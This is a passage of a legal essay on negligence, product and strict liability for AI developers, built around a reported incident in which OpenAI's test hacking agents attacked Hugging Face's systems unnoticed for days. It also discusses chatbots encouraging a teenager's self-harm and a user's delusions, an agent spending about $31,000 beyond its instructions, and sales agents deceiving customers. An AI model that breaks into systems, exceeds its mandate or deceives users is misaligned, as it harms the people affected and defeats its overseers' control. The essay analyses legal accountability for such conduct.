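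The duty also covers how a developer stores its model. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a thief who copies them has the whole model. OpenAI staff carried the weights of one model to the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory in locked metal briefcases, with an armed escort. A developer that guarded its weights badly could be liable to people the thief harmed with the model.

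The closest precedent is probably *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which arose from the anthrax letters of 2001. A Florida man died after inhaling anthrax, and his widow blamed poor security at the laboratories she said it came from. The Florida Supreme Court held that an organisation that holds such material has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. Ramakrishnan would apply the same reasoning to a developer that lends a dangerous model to an outside tester without checking whether the tester is trustworthy.

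Open release means posting the weights online for anyone to download. A developer can't take them back, and users with modest technical skill can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The duty of care applies whether or not the developer hopes to profit from the release. But open release also lets independent researchers study a model's inner workings, and a court could decide that this and other benefits justify limiting the duty.

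Courts sometimes make such exceptions. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to find out whether their customers have driving licences. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that employers have no duty to stop their workers from carrying COVID-19 home to their families, partly because of the consequences such a duty would have for the wider community. A developer could ask for a similar exemption when a few people misuse a widely useful product, but its case would be much weaker if its own agents had broken into a stranger's computers.

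### When the victim loses only money or peace of mind

The kind of harm would be a bigger problem for Hugging Face. It has described disruption and a great deal of time spent by staff, but not injured people or wrecked machines. Negligence law makes it much harder to recover damages for purely financial or emotional harm.

| Harm | Does ordinary negligence cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| An agent shuts down a hospital machine and injures a patient | Yes |
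| An agent destroys a company's servers | Yes |
| A company pays staff to investigate a break-in that damaged nothing | Usually not |
| An AI sales agent lies to a customer, who loses her savings | Usually not |
| A chatbot's sexual messages cause a child severe distress | Usually not, unless the distress has physical effects or another exception applies |

Courts worry that financial losses spread so widely that liability for them would expose defendants to almost unlimited claims. Choi explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that courts often leave such losses to contract law, since businesses can agree in advance who will bear them. That makes sense for a customer who can negotiate with OpenAI, but much less sense for a company that OpenAI's agents attack without warning.

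Choi notes that some courts have, as an exception, let data breach victims recover financial losses, and Hugging Face would probably rely on those cases. People whose private information leaks often do worse, because courts dismiss many privacy claims as too speculative. An Australian whose records an agent only read would have had trouble showing an injury under these rules.

If a human salesperson lies to a customer, the customer can sue the salesperson for fraud, and usually the employer too. If an AI agent lies to her, she can't sue the agent, because it is not a legal person, and she can't sue its developer for fraud, because the developer did not intend to deceive her. She has to claim that the developer was careless, and the developer will reply that it had no duty to protect her from a purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan calls the lack of any remedy in such cases the "remedial black-hole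 problem".

Ramakrishnan proposes to fill the gap by borrowing from criminal law and from the law of intentional torts, which are deliberate wrongs such as fraud or battery. Courts would recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things the law would forbid a person to do. A summary in The ALI Adviser gives theft, deceit and outrage (deliberately or recklessly causing someone severe distress by extreme conduct) as examples. The customer would still have to prove that the developer was careless, but it would no longer matter that she had lost only money.

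This would help Hugging Face a great deal, because a person who broke into its systems would be committing a crime. A court would have to apply the new duty to agents a developer uses internally as well as those it releases, but that seems a small step.

One objection is that crimes and intentional torts require intent, and scholars disagree about whether an AI system can have any. Ramakrishnan answers that an agent has intentions in the relevant sense if it can pursue goals, whether or not it is conscious. A more serious problem is that the proposal could bring back the unlimited claims that the old rule was meant to prevent. A single break-in at a company like Hugging Face could cause thousands of its users small losses of time and money. Courts would probably have to decide whom the new duty protects, and might limit it to the company whose computers the agent entered.

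Courts could instead treat the agent like an employee and make the developer automatically liable for its wrongs. Ramakrishnan objects that liability would then depend on irrelevant technical details. If a model made up the claim that a poisonous mushroom is edible, a court might well call the model negligent. But if the model found the same claim in a faulty database that its developer had supplied, the model might have behaved reasonably, even if the developer chose the database carelessly. Courts would do better to ask directly whether the developer was careless.

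### When a criminal uses the model

Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. If a criminal had used one of OpenAI's models to do it, OpenAI would argue that the criminal, not OpenAI, was responsible.

Courts usually accept this argument if the crime was unforeseeable. They are less likely to accept it if the danger of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In the anthrax case, the purpose of securing the laboratory was to stop someone from stealing the anthrax and using it. Similarly, a developer installs safeguards against hacking because some users will try to hack. If it carelessly leaves them out, it would have difficulty arguing that the hacking was unforeseeable.

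But a foreseeable crime does not by itself make the developer liable. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. The developer could have foreseen that a few students would turn to crime, but making it pay for every theft would be absurd. Teaching people to program is very useful, and it is hard to see what the developer should have done differently. The case would be stronger if the model had written the attack itself and the developer had ignored obvious signs of what the user was doing.

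Some courts have shielded gun makers from liability even for foreseeable criminal shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be socially undesirable or hard to administer. States have taken significantly different approaches, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect similar variation in AI cases. Unlike a gun maker, which loses control of a gun when it sells it, a developer that keeps its model's weights private can monitor how people use the model and cut off their access.

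A developer has a better defence if someone else changed the model. If a university badly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases and a patient is misdiagnosed, the university may be liable, but the original developer probably shouldn't be unless it had reason to expect the university to be careless. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, goes much further, arguing that only specific applications should create liability, not the underlying models. Ramakrishnan considers that indefensible because it would excuse the developer even when only the developer could have found the fault or installed the safeguard.

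Choi is not persuaded that OpenAI could shift responsibility to the agent itself, because a developer that sends out a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible even if it could not predict exactly what the system would do. A California statute, AB 316, also bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence, as Yao explains in *Acting with AI* (2026).

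Rejecting that defence does not settle how to divide responsibility between the developer and the user. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay about $31,000 for a corporate sponsorship. Yao would use the log of their interaction to find where the agent went beyond the job the man had given it. Dividing responsibility would be easy in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI both built the agents and ran the test.

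### What should OpenAI have done differently?

To prove breach, Hugging Face would have to identify a precaution that a reasonably careful developer would have taken. It could begin with OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), in which OpenAI wrote that the guardrails it uses on models it offers to customers would have detected the incident as unsafe. This statement would help Hugging Face because the precaution already existed, so its cost was probably low, and OpenAI apparently was not using it to stop this test.

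OpenAI might answer that it can't measure how well a model hacks if safeguards keep interrupting it. But it could presumably have watched the test and stopped it once the agents began attacking another company, without spoiling the measurement. The week OpenAI reportedly took to notice would be additional evidence of poor monitoring. OpenAI's report describes planned improvements to its network security and alerts, though Rule 407 would generally prevent Hugging Face from using them to prove carelessness.

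This makes the Hugging Face case relatively easy. But what if a developer takes every known precaution and its model still causes harm?

In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (2026), a manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses at length, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts in negligence cases ask whether the defendant should have taken some additional precaution. They do not ask whether a careful defendant should have carried on the activity at all. Some AI failures come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, so the plaintiff has no precaution to point to and "negligence doctrine has no purchase". Weil therefore favours strict liability.

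Weil's description of the law is partly right. If a truck driver takes a longer route because the view is nicer, he exposes more pedestrians to danger for a trivial reason. Ramakrishnan agrees that few judges, if any, would let a jury call that negligent. They would consider how carefully he drove, not whether he should have driven those extra miles.

But Ramakrishnan denies that the same is true of releasing an AI model. Relying on two cases, he argues that the release can itself be careless if a large risk remains after all known precautions.

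In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania described a drug company's duties as a continuum, from warning about a danger, to warning more strongly, to not selling the drug or withdrawing it. A company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows or should know is "too harmful to be used by anyone".

In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and injured a woman on the road. Lord Reid wrote that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without putting others in substantial danger, it should not be played there.

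These cases support Ramakrishnan's principle, but neither is a very encouraging precedent for plaintiffs. Few frontier models are too harmful for anyone to use. The woman in *Bolton* lost because balls so rarely left the cricket ground that the House of Lords thought a reasonable club could ignore the risk. The American Law Institute's Restatement also lets judges rule that there is no duty when a plaintiff claims that merely making a product was negligent.

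Ramakrishnan argues, more practically, that a developer would be foolish to tell a jury that it released a dangerous model it had no way of making safer, because that would invite punitive damages. He found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers he studied said that they had taken reasonable precautions.

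He seems to be right that negligence law can apply to the decision to release a model. But a narrower version of Weil's objection still holds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and that no known precaution would reduce it. The expected loss is $50 million. If the release is worth only $20 million to society, releasing the model is careless. If it is worth $1 billion, releasing the model is reasonable, and the victims get nothing if the disaster occurs. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, similarly questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from AI agents.

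The two scholars disagree partly about what courts would do and partly about who should bear the loss when a justified risk turns out badly. Ramakrishnan worries that making the developer pay for all the harm, when it gets only some of the benefits, would discourage useful releases.

### Would a professional standard be clearer?

Jurors would need some idea of what careful AI development looks like, but experts do not agree on what that is. Choi points out that the US government's AI Risk Management Framework lists broad principles such as safety and fairness but leaves measurements and thresholds to human judgment. Even experienced software engineers have never agreed on what "reasonable" software development is.

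Choi suggests borrowing the standard that courts apply to doctors and lawyers. A doctor is usually liable only for departing from the profession's established customs. If the profession has several schools of thought, a doctor who follows a minority school has taken due care, even if most doctors would strongly disagree with the treatment. Choi thinks AI developers may need similar freedom while their methods are changing quickly.

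This standard would still have some force. Experts would have to testify about what developers actually do, which would make those practices more public. Plaintiffs could also win when a practice was obviously unacceptable, perhaps such as running an unmonitored hacking test with a route to the open internet. Choi would like someone to compile a list of the worst AI practices, as government and industry bodies have begun to do for cybersecurity.

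But the professional standard seems too lenient for frontier developers. Medical schools and licensing boards keep up the standards of hundreds of thousands of doctors, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers, and they are racing each other. If they all skipped the same expensive test, skipping it would be the custom. The ordinary standard lets a jury decide that the whole industry has been careless, a possibility the court recognised in the case of the tugs without radios.

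### When misbehaviour is itself evidence of carelessness

Hugging Face is fortunate that OpenAI published a technical report. Most victims will know what the model did to them but very little about how the developer built and tested it. Finding out takes costly discovery and expert witnesses.

Courts can infer carelessness from some accidents under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell out of a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not show what had gone wrong inside, but he did not have to, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows if people handle them carefully.

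Ramakrishnan wants courts to create a similar rule for AI, which he calls the behavioural malfunction doctrine. If a plaintiff proved that the model behaved in a clearly unacceptable way and that this injured her, the judge would have to let the case go to the jury, even without other evidence that the developer was careless. The developer could present evidence of its precautions, and the jury could find for either side. Under a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful.

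He offers several possible definitions of a malfunction:

- The model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.
- It violated clear expectations that society has about safety.
- It did something its developer specifically intended it not to do, or should have intended it not to do.

Encouraging a child to commit suicide would count as carelessness. So would assuring a psychotic man that his mother is plotting to kill him, as a chatbot allegedly did before one of OpenAI's users killed his mother. A medical chatbot's plausible but mistaken diagnosis would not, because careful doctors make such mistakes too. The attack on Hugging Face would probably meet all three definitions.

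Critics of rules like this say that plaintiffs who don't need to prove carelessness will be less likely to investigate and expose it. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public. He also expects plaintiffs to keep investigating, because evidence of serious wrongdoing increases the damages they can win. In *Raine*, Adam Raine's parents relied on what the chatbot wrote to their teenage son, and also alleged that OpenAI had rushed the model to market over the objections of safety researchers.

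A more fundamental difficulty is that misbehaviour may not be good evidence of carelessness. We know from long experience that barrels rarely fall out of a carefully run warehouse. We have much less experience with AI agents, and if Weil is right, even a very careful developer may release one that does something terrible. Ramakrishnan thinks an egregious malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either missed a serious risk it should have detected or knew about the risk and released the model anyway. That is plausible when a chatbot encourages many users' delusions, but less convincing when it does one bizarre thing in billions of conversations. In the second case, the stronger version of the rule could come close to strict liability.

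### Did the carelessness cause the harm?

Even if Hugging Face proved that OpenAI's agents attacked it and that OpenAI was careless, it would still have to show that this carelessness caused or worsened the harm. If it claimed that OpenAI should have monitored the test better, for example, it would need evidence that better monitoring would have stopped the attack or made it less harmful.

OpenAI's statement about its guardrails would help here too. An early alert would not by itself have stopped the attack, but it would probably have given OpenAI time to shut the agents down, since they were active for days.

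Other plaintiffs will find this much harder. If a developer skipped a safety test, the plaintiff has to show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. Weil argues that this will often be impossible because AI models are opaque, and nobody can trace the harmful answer back through the model to the missing test. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have faced similar problems and have often relaxed the rules of proof.

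In failure-to-warn cases, a plaintiff can rarely prove that she would have read and obeyed a warning that did not exist. Many courts therefore apply a *heeding presumption*, assuming that she would have followed an adequate warning unless the defendant offers evidence that she wouldn't have. A user who relied on a chatbot's dangerous advice might benefit from this presumption if the developer had failed to warn users about a known fault.

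*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) could be useful in a wider range of cases. Doctors at a naval hospital told Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. She developed a rare and fatal lung disease. The drug might have caused the disease even at the proper dose, so it was hard to prove that the *overdose* was the cause. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a court or jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

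The same reasoning could help the victims of an escaped agent. It is careless to test a hacking agent without proper containment because the agent might escape and attack someone. If it does, a jury could infer that the poor containment was responsible, even if no one can reconstruct exactly what a better system would have done. But Ramakrishnan acknowledges that Calabresi's version of the rule may be unusually favourable to plaintiffs, and other courts might require more proof.

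Judges also tend to require less proof of causation when the carelessness is flagrant. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor went overboard, and nobody noticed he was missing until more than five hours after his shipmates had last seen him. The captain did not turn back. Nobody could show that a search would probably have saved him, but the Fourth Circuit held the shipowner liable for full damages. The California Supreme Court went further in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), after a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign. The court made the hotel prove that its violations had not caused the deaths.

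These cases help a plaintiff who knows which company injured her but can't prove that its carelessness made the difference. They help less if she doesn't know which AI model was involved, or whether one was involved at all. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a woman who may never find out that a criminal used an AI system to steal her bank password. If he used a model through the developer's own service, the developer may have a record of it, but if he ran a downloaded open model on his own computer, there may be no record that anyone else can obtain.

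## Is an AI model a product, and should liability be strict?

A plaintiff who sues for negligence has to show what the developer did wrong. She might have less to prove if the court treated the AI model as a product, or if developers were strictly liable, meaning that they had to pay for the harm their models cause however careful they had been. Courts have not settled whether AI models are products. Calling them products would help people injured by chatbots, but it would do little about some of the worst risks, such as those from models that are never sold. Strict liability for every kind of harm would probably discourage useful releases, but the case for it is better if it covers only catastrophes.

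### Why the label matters

If an accountant gives bad advice, the client has to show that the accountant was careless, because advice is a service and negligence law governs services. If a toaster catches fire, its owner can sue the manufacturer over a defect in the toaster itself. A chatbot that gives advice to millions of subscribers resembles both a service and a mass-market product.

Classifying an AI model as a product would matter least in states where courts follow the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement closely, because design claims there closely resemble negligence claims. It would matter more in California, where a plaintiff can use consumers' expectations to show that a design is defective. Product liability also generally covers every business in the chain of distribution. A firm that sold a homework app built on a frontier model could be liable for a defect in the model,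 even if only the developer could have found it.

### How manufacturers became strictly liable

In the nineteenth century, injured customers could usually sue a manufacturer only if they had a contract with it, and most had bought from a shop or dealer instead. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* that this system began to break down with mass manufacturing and the modern corporation.

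In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), MacPherson was hurt when a wheel on his car collapsed because its wooden spokes were defective. Buick pointed out that he had bought the car from a dealer, but New York's highest court held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to people who will foreseeably use its product, whether or not they bought it from the manufacturer. MacPherson still had to prove negligence, which he did by showing that Buick had not properly inspected the wheel.

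*Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944) began when a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. She could not show what the bottler had done wrong, but the California Supreme Court let the jury infer negligence from the explosion. Justice Traynor, writing only for himself, agreed that she should win but would have held the bottler liable whether or not it had been negligent.

Nineteen years later he wrote the same rule into law for a unanimous court in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). A man was using a power tool as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. The manufacturer argued that the man had waited too long to complain under its warranty, but the court held that this didn't matter. A manufacturer is strictly liable if it sells a product knowing that buyers will not inspect it for defects, and a defect then injures someone.

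This change mostly did not affect software. The 1998 Restatement defines products mainly as tangible goods. Many early programs were custom work for a single business, which looked like a service, and their failures usually caused financial loss rather than physical harm.

Judges were also reluctant to impose liability for words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate some poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's contents as a product, partly out of concern for free speech. It suggested that software might be different if it failed to produce the result its makers designed it for. A chatbot that misidentified a mushroom would resemble both the encyclopedia and the faulty software.

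Courts have recently disagreed about whether software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is one. In the litigation over teenagers' addiction to social media, a federal judge in California ruled in 2023 that certain design features of the platforms were products. A California state judge ruled the same year that the platforms were not, but let negligence claims go ahead. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot is a product. Ramakrishnan thinks these rulings may be the start of a general shift.

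### A chatbot that encourages self-harm

Suppose a teenager tells a chatbot that he is depressed, and it encourages him to harm himself. He survives with a serious injury, his family sues in California, and the court accepts that the chatbot is a product. The chatbot's behavior is probably not a manufacturing defect, because every copy of the model has the same tendency. The family would claim that the design was defective, and could use either of two tests.

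| | Consumer expectations | Risks and benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What jurors decide | Whether the chatbot was as safe as an ordinary user would expect | Whether the benefits of the design outweigh its risks |
| The family's best evidence | The conversation, and how the company advertised the chatbot | Tests showing that a feasible alternative would have responded safely |
| Need for expert witnesses | Little or none | Considerable |
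| The developer's likely answer | It warned users that the chatbot could give harmful answers | The alternative would have made the chatbot worse for other people |

The consumer expectations test suits this family well. Jurors don't need an engineer to tell them that a chatbot should not encourage a child to hurt himself. But the California Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the test applies only when jurors can judge a product's safety from everyday experience. Ordinary users have no clear idea how reliably a chatbot should catch a rare drug interaction, so a claim about that would probably have to rely on the risk-benefit test.

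Under California's risk-benefit test, the family would first have to show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the injury. The developer would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In states that follow the 1998 Restatement, the family would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

One plausible alternative is a separate program that looks for signs of suicidal intent and interrupts the conversation. An expert could replay the teenager's messages with and without it. A chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, so the expert would have to repeat the test many times and compare how often each version responded dangerously. A competitor's chatbot that reliably responded well would also help show that a safer design was feasible.

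The expert would also need to know how the safeguard affected everyone else. Ramakrishnan imagines a lawyer who truthfully tells a chatbot that he is researching AI liability and wants to discuss how it might respond to a depressed person. He later uses information from the conversation to kill himself. Ramakrishnan finds it hard to believe that any court would hold the developer strictly liable. A safeguard restrictive enough to prevent such a death might also block crisis counsellors and novelists.

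The family might also argue that the chatbot malfunctioned, meaning it plainly failed to do what its developer intended. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns that the 1998 Restatement's malfunction rule is too harsh on AI safety measures. A conventional safety device that meets its specifications but fails to protect a passenger has not malfunctioned. But developers usually define AI safety measures by their goals, such as "filter harmful content", so every harmful answer that gets through counts as a malfunction, however good the filter is. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" and would limit strict liability to malfunctions that frustrate consumers' expectations. The teenager's family would probably still win under that rule.

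### What product liability misses

Product liability requires a sale or some other distribution, so it does not cover many of the accidents that frontier developers worry about most. People harmed by an escaped internal agent, a stolen model or a model carelessly lent to an outside tester would have to rely on negligence claims.

Free open releases are harder to classify. The 1998 Restatement covers businesses that give products away to promote something else they sell, so it would arguably cover a company that released a model for that reason. It almost certainly would not cover a release with no commercial motive. Courts could extend the law to such releases, but then a hobbyist who downloaded the model and put it in a free app might be strictly liable too.

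Another limitation is that jurors in a product case judge the finished product, while much of what keeps a model safe happens elsewhere. Suppose a developer's software flags suspicious requests for employees to review, but the developer has too few reviewers and they miss an obvious hacker. Nothing is wrong with the model's design. The word "design" can also mislead when the problem is in the model itself, because developers find a model's weights through automated trial and error rather than writing them. Jurors asked to imagine an "alternative design" may actually need to decide whether the developer should have done more testing.

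Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, is much more optimistic and thinks few approaches to AI are as promising as products liability. She has argued elsewhere that a plaintiff in a product case can rely on the developer's choices about testing and about cleaning its training data. Ramakrishnan accepts this but expects jurors to misjudge how important those choices were.

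A plaintiff can often bring a negligence claim as well, but losing the product claim might defeat the negligence claim too. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that jurors who thought a car's design was not defective could not also find that General Motors had designed it negligently.

Product liability also began as protection for consumers, and some courts still take the buyer's point of view when the product has hurt someone else. After the Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued a company over the fertiliser in the bomb. The Tenth Circuit rejected their claim in 1998, partly because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. By the same reasoning, the victims of a cyberattack might lose because the AI model did exactly what its customer, the hacker, expected. (European law arguably avoids this problem by referring to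 the safety that a person is entitled to expect.)

### Is building frontier models like blasting with dynamite?

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities does not depend on a sale. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier developers to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, compares AI to nuclear energy because the creators of both acknowledged that their technology could do enormous harm that nobody fully understood.

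Unless a legislature acts, a court would have to decide whether frontier development meets the American Law Institute's definition. The 1977 version has six factors, which judges weigh together. Henson applied them to a tool that selects patients for extra care and favoured white patients over Black ones, and thought it arguably qualified. They apply to frontier development as follows:

1. *A high degree of risk of some harm.* A model with millions of users will almost certainly contribute to some injuries. The chance that it will cause a catastrophe may be small, and nobody can estimate it well.
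2. *A likelihood that the harm will be great.* This favours strict liability for models that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The developers' own warnings would be useful evidence.
3. *Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.* Weil's argument in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* about unpredictable behaviour relies on this factor, and Amodei's admission that nobody can reduce the risks to zero would support it.
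4. *The activity is uncommon.* Many people use AI models, but very few companies build the most capable ones. Blasting counts as uncommon for the same reason, although everyone uses the roads and tunnels.
5. *The activity is inappropriate to its location.* Blasting is more acceptable in a desert than in a city. A model that people can reach from anywhere has no comparable location, though a developer could test a hacking agent on isolated computers instead of ones connected to the internet.
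6. *The danger outweighs the value to the community.* This is probably the hardest factor for a plaintiff, because frontier models are useful to so many people.

Henson would have courts drop the factors about common use and location when they consider AI. That would help plaintiffs, but courts may instead give common use more weight. The American Law Institute's 2010 Restatement rules out strict liability for activities in common use, and Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in April 2026 that open models from China would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. Still, even a hundred developers would be far fewer than the people who drive cars, and driving is the standard example of a common activity.

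The factor about reasonable care may matter most. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic, flammable chemical in a rail yard near Chicago. The Seventh Circuit refused to hold the chemical's shipper strictly liable. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that the car had leaked because someone was careless, so the threat of negligence claims was enough to prevent such accidents. A court could reason similarly about the attack on Hugging Face, which better containment would probably have prevented. Weil's argument is stronger for a model that causes serious harm even though its developer tested and contained it properly.

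Courts have also been reluctant to apply this kind of strict liability to companies that sell dangerous things. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a suit against a gun maker, the Oregon Supreme Court required the danger to be inherent in the activity. Selling a gun did not qualify because the danger came from misuse. A developer could make the same argument if a terrorist misused its model. The argument would be weaker if the developer's own agent attacked a stranger during an internal test, because the developer would then be the one using the dangerous thing.

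A legislature could override these precedents. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm they cause.

A law based on dangerous capabilities would be harder to write. The ability to design a new pathogen without help would clearly count, and the ability to send emails quickly would not. The ability to find weaknesses in software is harder to classify, because attackers can use it to break into computers and defenders can use it to fix the weaknesses first. Ramakrishnan argues that the only sensible way to draw the line is to weigh a capability's risks against its benefits, which jurors already do in negligence cases. A law based on the size of the harm would avoid much of this difficulty.

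Henson would combine strict liability with insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents. Under the act, each nuclear operator must buy its own insurance, and if an accident costs more than its policy covers, all the operators contribute up to a limit. After an extraordinary accident, victims need only prove that it caused their losses. The limit on liability was meant to encourage companies to build reactors, and Henson thinks a similar limit would help the AI industry grow.

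### Would strict liability discourage useful releases?

In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), sparks from a steam-powered traction engine set fire to a haystack in England. The court made the owner pay. The judge wrote that if the engine did not earn enough to cover the damage it caused, it was "mischievous to the public" and ought to be suppressed.

That is right if the owner receives all the benefits of the engine. Ramakrishnan objects that AI developers do not. Suppose a medical chatbot produces benefits worth $500 million a year, but the developer receives only $50 million of them. The chatbot also makes reasonable mistakes that do $100 million of harm.

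| | Strict liability | Negligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's benefit | $50 million | $50 million |
| Damages it pays | $100 million | $0 |
| Developer's gain or loss | −$50 million | +$50 million |
| Likely decision | Withdraw the chatbot | Keep it available |

Society gains $400 million a year if the chatbot stays available, but under strict liability the developer would withdraw it. Under negligence law the developer would keep it available, and the injured patients would bear their own losses.

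The developer might also keep the chatbot but make it less helpful. If the developer had to pay whenever someone misused an answer about safe doses of a common medicine, it would have a good reason to make the chatbot refuse such questions, even though most people who ask them mean no harm. It might also prefer to sell to businesses rather than the public, who are more likely to use a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Ramakrishnan sees vaccines as a warning, because liability has probably driven useful ones off the market.

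Weil (2024) answers in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that governments should pay for the public benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. In the example, a subsidy of more than $50 million a year would keep the chatbot available, and the injured patients would receive compensation.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any government will set up such a scheme soon or could measure the benefits of so many uses. He also points out that a general subsidy would not change how the chatbot answers particular questions. A developer that had already received its grant would still save money by refusing the question about medicine. To prevent that, the government would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, which would take a lot of expertise.

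This reply works well against strict liability for everyday harms. It is weaker against a rule that covers only catastrophes, since a developer would not need to refuse questions about medicine to avoid a pandemic. But even that rule could have drawbacks. Ramakrishnan suggests that openly releasing a powerful hacking model might sometimes help defenders more than attackers, yet strict liability would still discourage the developer from releasing it. A catastrophe could also bankrupt the developer, which would weaken the deterrent.

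Ramakrishnan is open to a narrow form of strict product liability for egregious failures, such as a model encouraging a user's obvious psychotic delusions. Such a failure is strong evidence of carelessness, so the rule would seldom punish a careful developer.

### Can a model be careless?

Some scholars would treat a model like its developer's employee, an approach called vicarious liability. Under this approach, the developer would have to compensate a customer whom an AI sales agent cheated out of her savings, even if the developer had been careful.

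One limitation is that employers are liable only for what employees do as part of their jobs. Suppose a user sends an agent to buy party supplies, and along the way it defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation. Ramakrishnan thinks a court would have to interpret the rule very broadly to hold anyone liable. The rule fits an open model running on someone else's computer even less well, because the model no longer works for its developer in any normal sense.

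Fraud is fairly easy to recognise, but it is much harder to decide whether a model has been careless. A lawyer can ask a human doctor what symptoms she considered, but a model may produce a diagnosis without any reasoning that a court could examine. Some scholars would compare results instead, and treat a diagnostic model as careless if it made more mistakes than competent doctors.

That comparison works only while doctors make their diagnoses independently. If nearly all of them relied on the same model, a court would be comparing the model with itself and could never find it careless. The test could also excuse a model that was better than doctors on average but occasionally made a mistake that no doctor would make.

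For many tasks, there is no obvious comparison. If an AI system that runs a house burns it down, a court could compare it with a human housekeeper, with other household systems, or with other systems built on the same model, and Ramakrishnan sees no principled way to choose among them.

Vicarious liability could also encourage the wrong precautions. A developer might prevent cyberattacks by training its model to refuse suspicious requests or by checking the identity of everyone who wants to use the model's hacking abilities. If liability depended on how carefully the model behaved, the developer would have some reason to choose the training, even if the identity checks worked better.

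### Different rules for different harms

In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that no single rule will work for all AI. They think it is usually unworkable to treat every AI system as a product, to treat every one as a service, or to give every one immunity like that of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most liability for what their users post. They would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on how people use the AI and what kind of harm it causes.

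They also reject a common argument for strict liability. Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* reports that many tort scholars have concluded AI is so opaque that proving negligence or a defect will usually be infeasible. Abraham and Sharkey reply that a court can often judge the developer's conduct or the product's design without knowing what happened inside the model. In the case of the depressed teenager, jurors could read the conversation and compare the chatbot with a safer one.

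Using different rules seems sensible for simple cases, with product liability for the teenager's claim and negligence for a claim over stolen weights. But the same frontier model can work as both a tutor and a sales agent, and a single accident can involve several kinds of harm. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers, injured a patient and published a false accusation against her doctor, lawyers might spend months arguing about which rule applied to which loss. Ramakrishnan prefers to rely mainly on negligence because a general duty of care can cover a model's many uses, though he would have to expand that duty to protect people who lose only money.

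## What have lawsuits against AI developers achieved so far?

Lawsuits have won settlements for several families and probably sped up some protections for teenagers. But by early December 2026, apparently no jury had found a developer liable for an injury involving a chatbot or AI agent, and no judge had ordered a frontier developer to stop building a model. Most of the cases are less than two years old.

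| Case | Filed | Alleged harm | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | A 14-year-old's suicide | The parties settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | August 2025 | A 16-year-old's suicide | A judge joined it with eleven other cases in February 2026 |
| Seven suits against OpenAI | November 2025 | Four deaths and three mental health crises | Same proceeding as *Raine* |
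| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | December 2025 | A user's killing of his mother | Same proceeding as *Raine* |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI | June 2026 | Danger to children and deception of consumers | A request for a temporary order was pending in mid-November |
| Eight more states' suits against OpenAI | October 2026 | Much the same as in Florida | Awaiting rulings |
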